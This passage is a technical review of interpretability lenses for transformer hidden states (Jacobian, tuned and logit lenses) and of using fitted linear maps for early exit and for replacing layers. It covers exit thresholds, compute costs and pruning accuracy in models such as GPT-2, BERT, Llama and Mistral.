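The Jacobian lens measures how the target changes with h while c is held fixed. Regression also picks up the part of c that correlates with h. Suppose y = 0.5h + c, where h and c are single numbers with equal variance and a correlation of 0.8. The derivative with respect to h is 0.5, but the regression slope is 1.3. In a sentence about surgery, the state at "in" may correlate with what attention will later fetch from "shoulder". If so, a regression learns to predict the result of that later step from the state at "in". Yan and colleagues write the target as a function of h alone, which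 hides the contribution of c.

Ostrow and colleagues replace the regression account with one based on Lyapunov theory, the study of how small disturbances grow or fade in a changing system. In their analysis, the Jacobian lens favors directions in which, across many contexts, a disturbance grows or persists and affects successive positions in the same way. These directions may account for almost none of the variance in the hidden states, in which case a least-squares fit would gain little from capturing them. In a two-layer transformer trained on artificial sequences, the lens mostly ranked features in the order the theory predicted. The theory fits the lens's design well, but its predictions have passed tests only in toy models.

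### The model's computation or only its likely output

The main objection to fitted lenses comes from the second term in that formula. If later layers usually turn a representation of Mars into the answer "red", a well-fitted lens may output "red" before the model has computed it.

Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in the tuned lens. On a prompt where the model reaches "red" through the intermediate step "Mars", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards (their layer numbers run from 0 to 100 by depth), with "Mars" only at lower ranks in some layers. The logit lens showed word fragments below layer 58, and "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers.

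They then built six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts that appeared in neither the input nor the predicted output. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts best on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing in two sets where the next token was a period or a line break, as one would expect of a method that predicts the next token. In interventions on prompts that needed several reasoning steps, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for an intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or tuned lens's direction.

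The ranking reverses when the task is to match the model's next-token distribution. The tuned lens does best at every depth, as expected from its training, and the Jacobian lens does worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. Reported results on GPT-2 are similar. On the smallest GPT-2, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's top token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested, whether it was fitted on 30 sequences or 150. On the next size up, it did worse at 22 of 23 layers. These results don't refute the Jacobian lens as a way to find intermediate concepts, since its developers report the same weakness on Claude. The lens also did worse on the tokens one to five places ahead, which is harder to explain because its average includes future positions. But the text that follows is a poor proxy for an intermediate concept that the model may never write down, and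 the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

The tuned lens learns to imitate the model's output on ordinary text, but its early readouts can still differ from that output on unusual prompts. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM and GPT-Neo models prompts whose worked examples had wrong labels. Readouts from an early layer gave the right answer more often than the final layer, whose accuracy had fallen to chance. Belrose and colleagues also found that questions whose tuned-lens answer settled in later layers tended to be ones Pythia 12B had learned later in training.

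*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) applies the tuned lens to a case where the true next-token probabilities are known. Its sequences come from a hidden Markov model, a random process that emits tokens according to a state the observer can't see. The lens's intermediate readouts came closer to the true probabilities than the language model's own output did. The middle layers may have held a better prediction than the last layer, or the lens may have averaged out errors in the outputs it learned to imitate, in which case some of the improvement came from the lens.

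The doubt is greater in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens's matrix for Sonnet 4.5 was close to the identity in roughly the first third of the network. Without the offset, its readouts there were nearly the same as the logit lens's, so its advantage came from adding one constant vector to every state. If the tuned lenses that Gupta and colleagues used behave the same way, many of the common-word guesses they found in early layers come from the offset. The near-identity matrix could be partly an effect of training, since Belrose and colleagues' recipe starts from the identity, while least squares has no starting point.

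Mat probably also tends to skip steps, because it too learns from final states and picks up the same correlations. No published test has checked for this on prompts with known intermediate concepts. Mat can target any later layer, which suggests a partial remedy. A researcher could map layer 10 to a layer where the logit lens still yields "Mars", instead of to the end of the network, and decode the estimate there. The map could still predict steps that happen between those two layers, but it would not be trained to predict later ones.

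## Using the maps to skip computation

When an intermediate state already yields the final prediction, the remaining layers are unnecessary for that token. Early exit saves this computation by stopping at an intermediate layer once the prediction decoded there has high enough confidence. Yom Din and colleagues tried both mat and id as the decoding step to see whether better readouts allow earlier exits.

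### The exit rule

At position i in a text, the procedure after each layer ℓ is:

1. Multiply the hidden state by the matrix fitted from layer ℓ to the last layer. (With id, skip this step.)
2. Decode the result into a probability for every token.
3. Subtract the second-highest probability from the highest.
4. Output the top token if this gap exceeds a threshold. Otherwise run the next layer.

The threshold is

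0.9λ + 0.1·exp(−4i/N)

The user sets λ between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the model less likely to exit early. N is the average length of the test inputs up to the chosen position. With λ = 0.8, the threshold falls from 0.82 at the start of a text to about 0.72 at position N. If the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.85 and 0.07, the gap is 0.78, so the model would exit at position N but keep computing at the start of the text.

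The formula comes from Schuster, Fisch and colleagues' *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022), where N is the maximum output length. They found that changing an early token in a generated text does more damage than changing a late one, because more text depends on it, so they made the threshold strictest at the start. Yom Din and colleagues predict only one token per sentence, so the declining term doesn't serve that purpose in their experiment.

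### How many layers mat saves

Yom Din and colleagues ran the 24-layer versions of GPT-2 and BERT with many values of λ. For each value, they recorded Precision@1 and the average number of layers used. At a precision of 95%, the savings were:

| Model | mat | id | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.3 layers (13.8%) | 1.4 layers (5.9%) | 7.9 percentage points |
| BERT | 4.8 layers (20%) | 3.5 layers (14.6%) | 5.4 percentage points |

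The paper's abstract advertises the differences, 7.9% and 5.4%, as additional savings. They amount to 1.9 layers in GPT-2 and 1.3 in BERT.

These gains are small next to mat's lead in Precision@1 through most of GPT-2 XL. The 24-layer GPT-2 still has to run 20.7 layers on average to agree with the full model 95% of the time, and the logit lens trails mat by much less that late in the network. For both models and both maps, early exit did better than stopping every token at the same layer.

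The experiment chooses λ using the same sentences it uses for scoring, but a deployed system must fix λ in advance. Schuster and colleagues set their threshold in advance using a separate set of example prompts. They test thresholds from the strictest downwards and keep the lowest one that passes a statistical test. With 95% probability, the average difference from the full model's output then stays within a limit the user chooses.

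### Why a saved layer is not saved time

The layer counts don't include the computation needed for checking. In the 24-layer GPT-2 (GPT-2 medium), hidden states have 1,024 entries and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the unembedding matrix has about 51.5 million weights. A transformer block (one layer's attention and feed-forward parts) has about 12.6 million, and a mat matrix has about 1 million. Each weight is used in roughly one multiplication per token, so a single check takes about as much computation as four blocks.

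The full model needs about 353 million multiplications per token, for 24 blocks and one decoding. Early exit with mat runs 20.7 blocks on average, but decoding after each one brings the total to about 1,350 million, nearly four times as much. These estimates leave out attention's comparisons between positions, which add little computation in short sentences. Checking less often would reduce the total. A single check at layer 12 would use less computation than the full model if more than about 26% of tokens exited there, and a single check at layer 20 would need about 52%. Yom Din and colleagues report layer counts but no running times.

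Schuster and colleagues measured the same problem in T5, which has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. In one news summarization test, the 8-layer decoder used only 5.73 layers per token but performed about 2.3 times as many arithmetic operations as usual. The estimated speed still rose by a factor of 1.41, because the hardware can start on the next layer while it decodes the current one. This overlap hides the delay, but the extra operations still use energy and computing capacity.

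They also trained a small classifier that predicts directly from the hidden state whether it is safe to exit. The model then decodes only once per token, when it stops. Yom Din and colleagues did not try combining this classifier with mat, which could convert the hidden state at that point with only a million multiplications.

The checks add relatively less computation in BERT, because each block processes every position in the sentence but a check decodes only the masked one. For a 25-token sentence, a layer of the 24-layer BERT takes about 315 million multiplications and a check takes about 33 million. Saving 20% of the layers with mat would then cut the total number of multiplications by about 12%, compared with about 6% for id.

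### The states that later tokens need

Early exit also causes a problem when a model generates text. Suppose GPT-2 stops at layer 8 for the fifth token but needs all 24 for the sixth. At layer 12, attention uses the layer-11 states of all earlier tokens, but the fifth token has no layer-11 state.

When a token exits early, Schuster and colleagues copy its state from the exit layer to every skipped layer. Each skipped layer applies its own matrices to the copy to produce keys and values, the vectors that attention uses to weigh and combine earlier positions. They tested this with an oracle, a rule that is given the full model's answer in advance and exits at the first layer whose top token matches it. The decoder used an average of 1.53 of its 8 layers per token, and its score on a standard summarization measure fell only from 38.32 to 38.24. When they copied the exit layer's keys and values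 instead of its state, the score fell to 23.02.

This tolerance may not carry over to GPT-2, because Schuster and colleagues trained their model to predict from every layer, and its encoder always processes the full input. The repair also reduces the savings. In GPT-2 medium, the key and value matrices make up a sixth of a block's weights, so a skipped layer still requires a sixth of its usual computation if later tokens need it. Since Yom Din and colleagues fitted maps between all pairs of layers, mat could estimate each missing state instead of copying the old one, which would raise the computation to a quarter of a block's.

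"Jump to Conclusions" does not test this, or any generation of more than one token. Its experiment uses one position per sentence, with the states at all earlier positions fully computed. It therefore measures how early the model could stop computing one prediction after running every layer at the earlier positions. This limitation matters less for BERT, because it makes no further predictions after the masked word and can stop at the same layer for the whole sentence.

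Early exit may save less computation in newer models. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) let models exit once the scores decoded from an intermediate state were similar enough to the final ones, which again requires knowing the final output in advance. They looked for the largest share of layers that models could skip while reducing accuracy by no more than 5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama 2 7B could skip 4.69% of its layers, Llama 3 8B only 0.18% and GPT-OSS-20B 7.26%.

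A different exit rule could beat these figures, which Wei and colleagues treat as upper bounds. An oracle that exits once the top token is right, like the one in the T5 experiment, can stop while the other scores still differ from the final ones. Wei and colleagues also decode intermediate states directly, without a fitted map, so some of the apparent decline could come from newer models using different coordinates in their middle layers. Rerunning the test with mat would show how much.

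### Keeping some of the computation

A model can also use the maps on a fixed schedule, by running a few blocks, jumping over the next few with a matrix, and then running more blocks. Every token follows the same route, so the states from earlier tokens are available at each layer that runs. Yom Din and colleagues chose the schedule for the 24-layer GPT-2 in two ways. One repeats a regular pattern, such as running two blocks and then jumping over one. The other fixes the number of blocks to run and picks the schedule whose maps have the highest product of r² scores.

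Some schedules did better than a single jump to the end. Choosing the schedule by r² worked well when fewer than half of the blocks were run, but other schedules did better when more were run, perhaps because a good fit doesn't guarantee a good readout. Each extra jump takes only about a twelfth as much computation as a block.

The same regression can replace part of a block. Yom Din and colleagues fitted separate matrices to approximate the attention part, the feed-forward part or the two normalization steps, and used them in every layer from a chosen point to the end. When the replacement started at about layer 7 or later, all three variants matched the final prediction more often than a single jump from the same layer. Replacing attention did the least harm, even though only attention brings in information from other positions. They suggest that most of this information is gathered in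 the early layers, and that replacing the other parts gradually degrades attention's inputs.

These variants take far more compute than a jump. Replacing attention in GPT-2 medium leaves about 75% of a block's weights in use, and replacing the feed-forward part leaves about 42%. Normalization takes very little compute, so replacing it saves almost none. If attention is replaced from layer 12 onward, the whole pass takes as much compute as 21 blocks, compared with about 12 for a jump from that layer. A jump from layer 21 would be a fairer comparison, since it takes about the same compute.

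### Smaller maps

A full set of maps also takes up memory. Seshadri calculates that Phi-3-Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, needs over 292 million more for a map from each layer to the last, and that Llama 2 70B would need over 5 billion. He instead replaces each full matrix with two thin ones. In GPT-2 XL, the first compresses a state's 1,600 entries to 16 and the second expands them again. He keeps 30 dimensions for Phi-3-Mini and 40 for Llama 2 7B, about 1% of the width in each case. With a normalization step in front, each map has less than 3% of the full matrix's parameters.

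In all three models, the normalized version had better precision and surprisal (as defined in reverse earlier) than id through at least the first half of the layers. It did worse than the full matrices throughout and worse than id in late layers. Without normalization, the method failed on GPT-2 XL.

This pattern makes the small maps less useful for early exit. At 95% precision, the 24-layer GPT-2 ran nearly 21 layers on average, and that late in a network the small maps tend to be worse than no map. Using a small map instead of a full one also saves little computation. In Llama 2 7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, even a full map accounts for only about 11% of the multiplications in a check, and the unembedding accounts for the rest. The small maps make most sense where memory is short and a rough early guess is good enough.

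### Replacing blocks for good

More recent work mostly uses linear maps to remove blocks permanently, which avoids both the repeated checks and the missing states. One motivation came from *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2024), which measured how well a linear map predicts each layer's states from the previous layer's. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the scores were about 0.99 in GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM models.

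This number is less impressive than it sounds. If a block adds an update that is a tenth as long as the state and at right angles to it, copying the old state unchanged would score 0.99, even if the update were completely unpredictable. When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the old state and scored the update alone, linearity fell considerably. Still, they found that replacing the most linear layers with matrices, and then training those matrices to imitate the original layers, raised perplexity less than deleting the layers.

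*ReplaceMe* (Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues, 2025) does not train the remaining model. It replaces a run of consecutive blocks with one matrix and merges that matrix into the weights of the block before, so it adds no parameters. With a quarter of Llama 3 8B Instruct removed, the model kept about 91% of its average accuracy on a set of benchmarks. Its perplexity on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 3.11 to 15.88, compared with 2,217 when the blocks were deleted without adding a matrix. The map therefore repairs most of the damage but leaves a much weaker language model. Accuracy fell faster at higher compression, from 60.7% with a quarter removed to 38.6% with half removed.

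Attention again turned out to be the best part to replace. Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025), in *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, provide the comparison by speed that the GPT-2 experiment lacked. They fitted matrices with offsets for the 32-layer Mistral 7B and measured its average accuracy on eight benchmarks and its generation speed:

| Change to the model | Accuracy | Relative speed |
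|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 1.00 |
| Delete attention in 8 layers | 69.4% | 1.22 |
| Replace attention in 8 layers | 70.0% | 1.20 |
| Replace attention in 12 layers | 68.3% | 1.27 |
| Delete 8 whole blocks | 56.2% | 1.34 |
| Replace 8 whole blocks | 59.4% | 1.31 |

At similar speeds, replacing attention with a matrix in 12 layers preserved much more accuracy than replacing 8 whole blocks. But deleting attention in 8 layers preserved almost as much accuracy as replacing it, so the model needed little of that attention and the matrix added little. The matrix helped more with 16 layers, where replacement scored 58.8% and deletion 52.9%. Layers without attention also store no keys and values, so removing attention from 8 of the 32 layers cuts the memory they use by a quarter.

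*SHIFT-LLM* (Bahri, Li and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these methods, fits only the update: it keeps the state that entered the missing block and adds a linear estimate of what the block would have contributed. On Qwen2-1.5B with a quarter of its blocks removed, this raised average accuracy from 45.8% to 46.9%, while fitting the whole output state lowered it to 37.0%. Plain least squares would give the same result either way, because the matrix for the whole state is the identity plus the matrix for the update. The difference probably comes from the penalty on large coefficients, which pulls the update fit towards leaving the state unchanged and the whole-state fit towards erasing it. Reducing the rank of the matrix would have a similar effect.

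Seshadri's small maps may do worse than id in late layers because they force the whole state through a few dozen dimensions. A small correction added to the unchanged state would instead include id as a special case.

Bahri and colleagues measured a speed-up of 1.27 times on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a quarter of its blocks replaced. Replacing blocks instead of deleting them raised accuracy by 1 to almost 16 percentage points, depending on the rule for choosing the blocks. On Vicuna 7B, replacing them sometimes lowered accuracy, by 4.4 points with one rule.

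All these accuracy figures come from multiple-choice tests, which can miss serious damage. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without replacing them with linear maps. Fine-tuning restored about 90% of the model's performance on multiple-choice tests. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model must work out in writing, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 0.9%, and fine-tuning on the same kind of problem raised it only to 51.5%. Some of the loss was in basic arithmetic, which got worse even when the model had to produce only the first token of an answer. Linear maps might preserve more of these abilities than deletion does, but multiple-choice scores can't establish that.
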